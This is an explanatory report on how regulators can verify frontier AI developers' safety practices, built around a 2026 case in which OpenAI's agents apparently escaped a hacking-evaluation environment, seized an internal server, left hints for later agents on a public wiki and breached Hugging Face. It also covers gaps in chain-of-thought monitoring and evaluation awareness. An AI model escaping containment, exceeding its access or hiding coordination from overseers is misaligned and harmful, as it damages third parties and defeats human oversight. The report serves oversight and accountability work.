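# How regulators can verify frontier AI developers' safety practices without a permanent presence inside them

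## What an outside regulator needs to check and who can see it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Most frontier developers publish a safety framework that describes which risks they test their models for and what they will do at each level of risk. A company's safety practices are what it actually does to find and limit risk. Nobody can tell from the framework alone whether the practices match it, and some governments have given a public authority legal powers to find out.

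An outside regulator has legal powers to investigate a developer but no staff of its own on the premises. The main example so far is the EU's AI Office, which gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Next Web reported a few days earlier that the office would be able to demand documentation, run evaluations and request access to models. It also reported that fines could reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover and that the unit in charge had 36 people.

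The information gap is the difference between what is true of a developer's safety practice and what the regulator can establish. Local information would help close it. This is knowledge that people pick up by working in or with the company and that its formal reports may not contain, for example that a monitoring tool skips certain training runs or that one manager tends to overrule the testers. Employees have plenty of local information, and intermediaries have some. Intermediaries are people and organisations between the regulator and the developer that observe the developer and may pass on what they learn, such as auditors, suppliers, and firms that a model has harmed. An intermediary has embedded access if it has continuing access to systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's.

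### Five practices and the evidence for them

A regulator has five practices to verify: testing, internal monitoring (watching models while they run inside the company), security, release decisions and incident handling. The developer's public description of each is easy to get and settles little. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that public information rarely shows under what exact conditions a developer ran an evaluation, or whether it softened or held back negative findings. They propose audits instead. An audit is a check of a developer's claims or compliance against stated criteria, resting on evidence the auditor has examined, and the evidence they have in mind includes model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. For the five practices it would look roughly like this:

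| Safety practice | Evidence that would prove it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Results for every model version, including versions for internal use only; the exact conditions (which safeguards were off, what tools and network access the model had); full logs | Research and evaluation teams; outside testers, for the tests they ran |
| Internal monitoring | A list of everything the company's models are running on, next to a list of what the monitors cover; every alert and what staff did about it | Security and research staff |
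| Security | Network settings, access rights, results of attempted break-ins, known weaknesses and the dates of repairs | The security team; outside security firms; software suppliers, for faults in their own products |
| Release decisions | The papers that decision-makers had in front of them, objections, conditions, dates | Senior managers and internal safety bodies, which at OpenAI are a Safety Advisory Group of staff and a Safety and Security Committee of the board |
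| Incident handling | Alert times, messages among responders, the decision to stop or carry on, notices to third parties | On-call staff, security leaders and lawyers; the affected firm, for its own side |

Most of what the right-hand column lists is inside the company. Test results are also uncertain because of evaluation awareness, which means that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In every row, the regulator also needs completeness, meaning that the records leave out nothing they should contain. For example, nine accurate incident files prove little if a tenth file is missing.

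A true answer about internal monitoring can still mislead a regulator. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI had long monitored its models' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. If a regulator had asked about this in June, OpenAI would have truthfully said yes. But in its technical report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that the monitoring had concentrated on internal coding work rather than on research workloads, and the models broke out of a research environment. A regulator would have found this gap only by comparing the two lists in the table.

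Release decisions are harder to follow than they look, because only the launch is public. The model that did most of the damage in July was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to models that a company has placed on the market, so it may not cover a prototype like that one.

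### Who knew what in July 2026

Most of the dates come from the two companies' own publications: Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, the first public statement by OpenAI (2026) on 21 July, and OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The date for the EU comes from a news-agency report, Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The last row is less well sourced because it rests on Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a website's summary of a Euronews article. An empty cell means no new knowledge is on record.

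| Date (2026) | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Regulators and police | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees agents (models acting on their own through software tools) exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | | | |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to a hacking evaluation; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | | | |
| 5–7 July | A second alert; responders find that agents have taken over an internal server, open a security incident and rebuild the server; hacking evaluations resume on 7 July | | | |
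| 11–13 July | Does not know that its agents are inside Hugging Face | The intrusion spreads over a weekend | | |
| About 13–15 July | Still does not know | Detects and contains the intrusion; cannot tell which model is behind it | | |
| 16 July | | Publishes its disclosure | Police have Hugging Face's report by now, without a culprit | Learns of an attack by an autonomous AI system of unknown origin |
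| 17 July | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack touched OpenAI's data | | | |
| 19 July | An alert about its own systems; staff begin to stop the evaluations but see no link to Hugging Face | | | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, gets in touch and makes the link | Replies that it has already replaced two of the credentials and that the name of an OpenAI server turned up in its own investigation | | |
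| 21 July | Publishes its first statement | | | Learns that OpenAI's models did it |
| By 23 July | Has notified the European Commission | | The Commission confirms the notification | Learns of the notification |
| 2 August | | | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin | |
| 26 August | Publishes its technical report | | | Learns of the warning signs in May and June |
| By 14 October | | | The AI Office has sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, having found their voluntary disclosures insufficient | Learns of the questions |

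So the victim knew of the attack at least four days before the developer did. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. The date of that contact is slightly uncertain; *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI, puts it on 16 July. Hugging Face also had good evidence. Its forensic timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. But Hugging Face didn't know who the attacker was, and OpenAI held the records that could identify the attacker.

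The victim reported the attack to police, who were the first public authorities to hear of it. OpenAI told the Commission at some point before 23 July, but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave no details of the exchange. OpenAI had made the link only on 20 July, so a stricter reporting deadline would have given the regulator two or three more days' notice at best. The longer delay was the eight weeks between an internal team's observations in late May and the discovery on 20 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This is a narrower admission than The Next Web's headline suggests, because an earlier response might still have failed to stop the agents.

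### Three parts of the information gap

The incident contains three different kinds of ignorance on the regulator's side, and a remedy for one does little for the others.

Developers withhold some of what they know, though not always for sinister reasons or unlawfully. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September 2026 that the AI Office knew of another OpenAI incident, called "RubyGems", and was in contact with the company about it, but had received no formal report. The law is not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times and refused to give details of the full set.

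When a developer has information but would rather not share it, a regulator can compel disclosure. It can send a request for information (RFI), which is a formal demand for documents or answers. The Commission had sent RFIs to more than 30 AI providers by 1 September, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). A regulator can also ask for an attestation, a signed statement that something specific is true, which makes a named person accountable if it is false. (Hardware can sign attestations too.)

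Regulators can also miss conduct that happens between checks. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers to store results and leave hints for later agents. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color. The edits were on a public website, but an inspector who visited OpenAI in April and returned in August would have missed the episode unless someone had kept the logs and the inspector had thought to ask for them. In the intrusion at Hugging Face, the agents went from one foothold to administrator-level control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

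Conduct between checks depends on the detection probability, the chance that the regulator finds a given violation within a given period. Asking harder questions during a visit raises this probability only slightly. More frequent or less predictable checks raise it more, as do a duty to keep logs and the presence of someone who already has embedded access. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit conclusion that was accurate when reached may become misleading within days or weeks because the systems keep changing. They propose combining periodic deep assessments with reviews after major events and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

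Some facts are unknown even to the developer. If the AI Office had already had its powers on 15 July and had asked OpenAI whether any of its models had attacked another company, OpenAI would have answered no in good faith. The threat of a fine would not have made that answer more accurate. Heavy penalties for known incidents could even give a company a reason not to look. To uncover what nobody yet knows, a regulator can require monitoring of everything a company runs, have someone independent test the models and their containment, or open a channel for reports from the people affected. OpenAI claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate about a case it had already studied, so it may be generous, but it does suggest that OpenAI could have obtained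 the missing information.

Much information is neither deliberately withheld nor unknown to everyone at a company, because different employees know different things. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet. In early July, according to the technical report, neither the agents' message board nor the significance of their exchanges was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. A request for information (RFI) to OpenAI's lawyers would have produced only what their search found, possibly nothing, while the right engineer might have explained in ten minutes what the team had seen. Local information like this is the reason to compare informal sources with formal powers.

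### Four questions to ask of any monitor

Anyone who might keep watch on a developer, whether the regulator itself, an auditor, an employee or a firm like Hugging Face, is open to the same four questions:

1. What can it see?
2. What can it compel?
3. What does it gain or lose by reporting?
4. Does its report reach someone who can act?

What each party can see depends on its position and the terms of its access. Hugging Face saw its own servers in great detail but nothing of OpenAI's. OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that their brief covered only 7 to 13 July, which left out the warning signs of May and June. The AI Office has strong powers to compel disclosure, which almost everyone else lacks. Neither an employee nor a victim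 can order a developer to open its logs, though a victim can sue and ask a court to do so.

It is easy to overlook what people stand to gain or lose by raising a problem. Hugging Face had to admit a breach to warn its customers, and it did so publicly within days. An auditor paid by the developer could lose a client. On-call staff who stop an evaluation delay their colleagues' work and have to explain themselves if the alarm was false. It is unknown whether any of these incentives influenced the decision of 27 June.

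The team that noticed the internet access in May was inside the only organisation that could stop it, yet the agents were still able to carry on for weeks. Hugging Face's disclosure reached OpenAI by 17 July at the latest, but OpenAI's hacking evaluations were still running on 19 July because nobody at either company had yet realised that the disclosure was about OpenAI's own agents.

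## What the law lets regulators demand

The EU's AI Act sets out a complete procedure for investigating a frontier developer, from the first suspicion to the fine. American state laws mostly require developers to publish and report, and rely on an attorney general to sue those that don't. The UK has no law of either kind and tests models by agreement with the companies.

### How an EU investigation would run

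The Act's heaviest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission enforces these duties through the AI Office. Some articles name the Commission and others the office, but legally they are the same body.

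An investigation can begin with the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the office. According to the European Commission, they serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, and most work at universities. The panel's main power, according to the text of the law on the Commission's *Article 90* page, is to send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and it may include information the panel gathered on its own initiative. The panel could therefore have based an alert on the agents' use of the German wiki, without any report from OpenAI.

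The panel cannot compel anyone, so if it needs documents for its own work, it has to persuade the Commission to ask for them. The Commission can start investigating without an alert. In practice, the panel's influence may come more from its advice. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping their developers' control, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that the AI Office followed the experts' advice when it sent requests to Anthropic and OpenAI.

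As a next step, Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation a developer must already keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible for what they send. Before making a request, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. This is the closest the procedure comes to a conversation with the people who run the tests, although the developer can choose whom to send. The office requested information within a month of gaining the power to do so.

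If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* allows this in two situations, in both cases after the office has consulted the board of national representatives that helps to apply the Act:

- The office wants to assess compliance, and the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient.
- The office wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert.

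In a compliance case, the office must first try to get what it needs from documents. In a risk case, it can examine the model without taking that step, which makes the panel's alerts more valuable than their modest wording suggests.

Article 92 mentions access through APIs (the interfaces through which software uses a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but leaves much unspecified. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, adds detail and allows the regulator broad access. This may cover the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may also extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The developer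 must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, so a slow connection or a stripped-down copy of the model would be a breach.

The Commission may require the developer to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do. The stated reason is to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the regulator's queries would learn what the regulator was looking for and could train the model to do well on those questions.

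Employee-level access to a model is still much less than embedded access. Evaluators get it for a particular evaluation, and even if they can run the model in every possible configuration, they gain no right to read the safety team's messages or attend the meeting that decides on a release. Of the five safety practices, evaluation checks the developer's own testing well and its security partially. To check release decisions and incident handling, the Commission would again have to rely on documents.

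The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, either from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider, among other things, any contracts they had with a developer in at least the preceding 12 months. This could be awkward, because people who can test frontier models often learned how by working with the companies. The panel's members include Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI before release. Under the regulation, the Commission must take such ties into account, but they don't automatically disqualify an expert.

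### From a finding to a fine

Once the Commission has found a problem, *Article 93* lets it ask a developer for three kinds of measures. It can ask the developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 covers appointing a representative in the EU), to reduce a risk if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The first of these doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. On a plain reading, then, the Commission can't order better risk mitigation based on documents alone, though it could fine the developer for breaching Article 55 without an evaluation. The developer can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding.

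Because all this takes time, the implementing regulation provides for interim measures. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, the Commission can act on a prima facie finding, one that looks right on first examination. It can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The four grounds for a fine are breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models, failing to answer a request for information properly, ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, and refusing access for an evaluation.

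In each case the developer must have acted intentionally or negligently, which limits what a regulator can learn by threatening a fine. To fine OpenAI for a good-faith denial in mid-July, the Commission would have had to show that the company was negligent in not knowing its denial was false, and the evidence of negligence was in the alerts and messages that the Commission had not seen.

Developers also have procedural rights. The article reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page gives model developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. Under that law, a company normally gets at least ten working days to put its case before an authority acts against it. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission must impose the fine within five years of the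 conduct. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten, not counting time spent in court. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Staff and premises

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act don't let the Commission enter a model developer's offices or question its staff. Article 75 does, but for overseeing AI systems, the products built on models. A 2026 amendment to the article put the AI Office in sole charge of most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. A chatbot that runs on its maker's own model, such as ChatGPT, fits this description.

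For those systems the office has the powers of a classic inspectorate. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* page, its officials may:

- enter business premises in the EU,
- examine and copy books and data,
- ask staff for oral or written explanations and record the answers,
- seal premises and records during an inspection,
- order a company to retain data and documents.

If a company obstructs an inspection, national authorities and, if necessary, the police must help. Some countries require a judge's permission for entry. The judge may check whether the inspection is arbitrary or excessive but may not ask to see the office's case file.

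The power to order a company to retain data may be the most useful of these for verification, because regulators cannot obtain a log that the company has already deleted. Articles 91 to 93 do not include this power for models.

The office might want to inspect a chatbot to learn about the model behind it, which the text neither clearly allows nor forbids. Article 75a restricts the use of what inspectors collect to "the purpose of this Regulation", and the rules on models are part of the same regulation, so evidence from a product inspection might be usable in a model case. But the office must be supervising a system when it enters, and a company would surely challenge an inspection that was obviously about something else. The power of entry also stops at the EU's borders, and OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their research in San Francisco. The article mentions remote inspections, in which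 officials could presumably question staff in California, but French or Irish police could not help them get answers there.

The sanctions for misleading an inspector are also lighter for AI systems than for models. A law firm's overview on Mondaq gives a maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for false or incomplete information about systems, compared with 3% for models. The office can also send a "simple" request about a system, which the company may ignore as long as it doesn't give a false answer. Only a request in the form of a decision is binding.

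### Models that a company has not released

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission had no jurisdiction over the July incident. But a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that, although the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

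The official's reading has some support in the text, because the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". But nobody at OpenAI intended a real-world test, and a court might find it odd that an accident could turn exempt research into regulated conduct. The Commission may soon have to argue the point. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. The sources also said it might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

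Even on the official's reading, the regulator gains its rights only after an escape. A developer that ran a dangerous experiment would have no obligation to the Commission if nothing escaped, whether because of good containment or luck.

The reporting duty has a similar weakness. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets limits of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI told the Commission within about three days of linking its agents to Hugging Face, so it seems to have met the five-day limit. But the limits run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. On the later wiki case, Infobae's *Unión Europea examina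 un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) reported that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but did not give the date. Without it, outsiders cannot judge whether the report was on time.

Signatories of the code also promise to send the AI Office their safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time they put it on the market. The office therefore starts an investigation with more information than the public has. Complaints can add to that information. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a channel, opened by the Commission on 31 July, through which companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer.

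### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, gives the state much less access than the EU has. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, explain any material change within 30 days, and publish a report when it releases a new model. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must say why and keep the full version for five years.

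California law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer notifies the office of another reasonable schedule. They can cover prototypes that will never go on sale. The developer writes the summary, though, and the law doesn't entitle the office to the assessment itself.

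Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law as signed lists four types of incident. Two of them, theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and the law reserves "catastrophic" for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. The July intrusion seems to fit none of these three. It might fit the fourth, which covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But this doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and lawyers could dispute whether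 a hacking test is designed to elicit an escape.

Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Violations include false statements about catastrophic risk and failure to follow the company's own framework. Penalizing that failure turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but to prove a violation the Attorney General has to find out what the company did. The law doesn't authorize inspections of a company or tests of its models. He has to use the general investigative powers of California's government departments to subpoena documents and witnesses, or sue and obtain evidence through the court. Requests without legal force may not be enough. His complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company refused to give details of all its losses of control.

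New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul's office said when she signed it in December 2025 that it follows the Californian model, with published safety protocols and enforcement by the state's attorney general. It sets a different deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and different penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office for frontier developers within the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Permanent staff who read the reports could notice contradictions between them that a prosecutor with many other duties might miss.

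Illinois' SB 315 provides for a different source of evidence, outside audits of developers. All three states also rely partly on employees coming forward, and California's law protects certain employees who do.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the British institute

The federal agency with the most relevant powers is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide probe of AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC has no frontier AI law to apply, so it relies on the FTC Act, which forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. A company that advertised a safety practice it didn't follow could be liable for deception. If a company had made no promises about an unsafe practice, the practice would be harder to challenge, because the FTC would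 have to show that it was likely to cause consumers substantial injury.

Within those limits, the FTC can demand a lot of information. Section 6(b) of the Act lets it order companies to answer written questions, even if it suspects no particular violation. In 2025 it used this power to question seven companies about companion chatbots. When it investigates a possible violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers and sworn testimony. So the FTC can question an engineer in San Francisco under oath, which the AI Office cannot do. But it has no special right to test a model, and it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. Instead, it usually gets an order, often with the company's agreement, which may require regular outside assessments. If the company breaks the order, it faces civil penalties, which were about $53,000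 per violation in 2025.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has no statutory powers over developers. In May 2026, three months before the AI Office's powers began, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the institute was nonetheless the only government body to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model directly. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the model without getting access, though OpenAI had offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber voluntarily. Agreement can work faster than law, and a company that expects useful results from a capable tester has a reason to agree. But the company can refuse the next time or set conditions, and the institute could not legally compel access. The AI Office now has a legal right to access, but whether this will produce access as good as the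 institute's is still an open question.

### The powers compared

| Regime | Demand documents | Question staff | Test models | Enter premises | Require an audit | Receive incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Yes | No | Yes, with up to employee-level access | No | No, but can appoint experts to evaluate a model | Yes, without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
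| EU AI Act: systems built on the maker's own model | Yes | Yes, during an inspection | Can order access to systems and explanations of them | Yes, within the EU | Can appoint outside auditors to assist it | Yes, for high-risk systems | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for false information; more for other breaches |
| California SB 53 | Only through general subpoena powers or a lawsuit | Only through general subpoena powers or a lawsuit | No | No | No | Yes, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation |
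| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Through the attorney general's general subpoena powers | Through the attorney general's general subpoena powers | No | No | No | Yes, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US FTC Act | Yes | Yes, under oath | No specific power | No | Only as part of an order or settlement | No | Usually none for a first violation; about $53,000 per breach of an order |
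| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | No | No | No | None |

No authority in the table has a right to watch a developer's internal work as it happens. The EU comes closest on paper, because its implementing regulation mentions "real or near real-time information shared through APIs" and lets the Commission decide how and for how long a developer shares it. But this provision only covers how information is shared. The Commission would still need grounds to demand the information and would have to know which data to name. California receives developers' own accounts of their internal use every three months.

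The FTC could later have summoned the OpenAI staff who handled the 27 June alert, and the AI Office could have asked for any record they made. But no regulator had the right to be told of the alert that day, and a regulator that didn't know about it had no reason to ask.

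## Requesting records and testing whether they are complete

A regulator that asks a general question about monitoring is likely to get a general assurance. It learns more by asking for a claim that a particular record could disprove.

### Four claims in one sentence

When a developer says "we monitor our internal AI agents," it is making at least four claims, and a regulator needs to request records for each one separately. The claims are that the monitor receives the agents' activity, that it flags most of what it should, that a person looks at the flags in time, and that someone with the authority to stop the agents then makes a sensible decision.

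| Part of the claim | What to request | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of all agent activity that reached the monitor, broken down by type of work | The computing cluster's scheduling or billing log, next to the monitor's own intake log |
| Rate of missed events | The share of planted misbehaviour that the monitor failed to flag | Results of every test in which staff planted forbidden actions, including tests they abandoned |
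| Review time | The time from each alert to a person's first look at it, with nights and weekends shown separately | Timestamps in the system where staff handle alerts |
| Escalation | What happened after each serious alert, who decided it and why | Decision notes, messages among on-call staff, and a list of alerts that staff closed without action |

The billing log is useful because the company keeps it for reasons unrelated to safety. Chips are expensive, and managers want to know which team is using them. If agents used ten million hours of computing time in a month and the monitor received the activity from eight million, the company would have to explain the other two million. The breakdown by team would show who had used them. At OpenAI before July, the monitor would presumably have received the activity from only a small share of the research teams' hours. The comparison can't show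 what agents do on other people's computers, though.

Missed events are the hardest part to measure because nobody recorded them. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) mentions METR's testimony to Congress that many frontier developers mainly rely on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on instructions in the prompt to restrain them. Staff can check an AI monitor by planting misbehaviour and counting how much of it the monitor flags. This takes a fair number of tests, because even if the monitor catches all of 29 planted events, the developer can rule out a miss rate above 10% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 5%. Testers can also plant only the kinds of misbehaviour they can imagine, and few testers in May 2026 would probably have planted an agent that left hints for its successors on a German wiki.

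Average review times can be misleading. A company whose staff review alerts within four hours on average may still take two days to review those that arrive on a Friday night, and the Hugging Face intrusion spread over a weekend.

Escalation can fail even when every step before it has worked. OpenAI's responders looked into the 27 June alert, so it would have counted as a success in statistics on coverage and review time. To judge whether the advice to let the run continue was sensible at the time, a regulator would need a record of the reasoning behind it, which may not exist.

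If each of the four parts works nine times out of ten and the failures are unrelated, the company stops only about two-thirds of harmful events (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). In practice the failures are probably related, because there are many chances to catch an agent in a monitored environment but none in an unmonitored one. The regulator should therefore ask for figures by type of work rather than one figure for the whole company.

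### Documents a regulator can start from

A regulator in the EU doesn't have to start from nothing. The technical documentation that developers must keep includes details of how they developed the model, and national authorities can have the AI Office request it on their behalf, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice have promised more. Besides the safety framework, they owe the office:

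- a report on each new model that explains why the developer considers its risks acceptable, under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold, and how the company decided to go ahead,
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation of the model, and more if the office asks,
- for each serious incident, the chain of events, the cause as far as the developer knows it, and any related pattern of near misses.

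Signatories must also keep records of their evaluations, safeguards and key decisions about risk, so the office can request them later. A prototype for internal use may never get a model report, though, because it doesn't go on the market. The developer also draws the samples, so the regulator has to trust that they are random.

The code also helps a regulator find the right person to ask. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) confirms that they must describe this allocation in their safety frameworks. In a request about escalation, the regulator can therefore ask what the owner of the risk knew and when. The company's lawyers may still write the answer, but they would have to consult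 that person first.

The reasoning in a model report is close to what engineers call a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims that together would establish it, and includes the evidence for each one and the assumptions made. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people.

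For internal agents, the main claim might be that the company will stop any research agent before it does serious damage outside. The smaller claims would give figures for the four parts of monitoring. The company might claim, for example, that its monitor covers every environment with network access, misses no more than 5% of planted events, and gets a person's attention within two hours, and that on-call staff can stop any run without asking permission. One assumption would be that an agent needs more than two hours to do serious damage. The record of the July intrusion is relevant to that assumption, and a more capable model could make it false even if the monitoring stayed the same.

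With a safety case like this, the regulator knows what each record is for. If the company's timestamps show that reviews take nine hours at weekends, the main claim fails. The company has also committed to figures in advance, which makes it harder to argue after an incident that nine hours was acceptable all along.

Safety cases can mislead regulators because developers write them to reach a favourable conclusion. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had completed a safety case for the type about a year earlier. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. They had left more than 40% of the hazards they identified open, and the customer accepted the document anyway. A regulator that had asked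 for the list of open hazards, instead of the finished argument, would have seen the problem quickly.

### What the AI Office asked in August 2026

The AI Office regards technical dialogues with developers as its "first tool of choice" and may use formal powers if these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information in the last week of August 2026.

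Sources disagree about the day the Commission sent the requests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, and he is well placed to know because his firm represents model developers. A law firm's note on Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that a spokesman had confirmed the requests had gone out. The same day, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reports that Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn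 on the weekend of Saturday 29 August, which probably explains the later date.

The requests were binding, although the letters bore the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, used much the same words, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. A company may ignore a "simple" request when the AI Office is supervising a product built on a model. But Article 91, which covers the models themselves, has no such category and obliges the developer to supply what the Commission asks for. Virkkunen had announced in June that such requests "will become mandatory" from August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A company that stayed silent would probably have had a second chance, because the Commission can follow an unanswered request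 with another one, and a company that ignores this too risks a fine, according to Euractiv.

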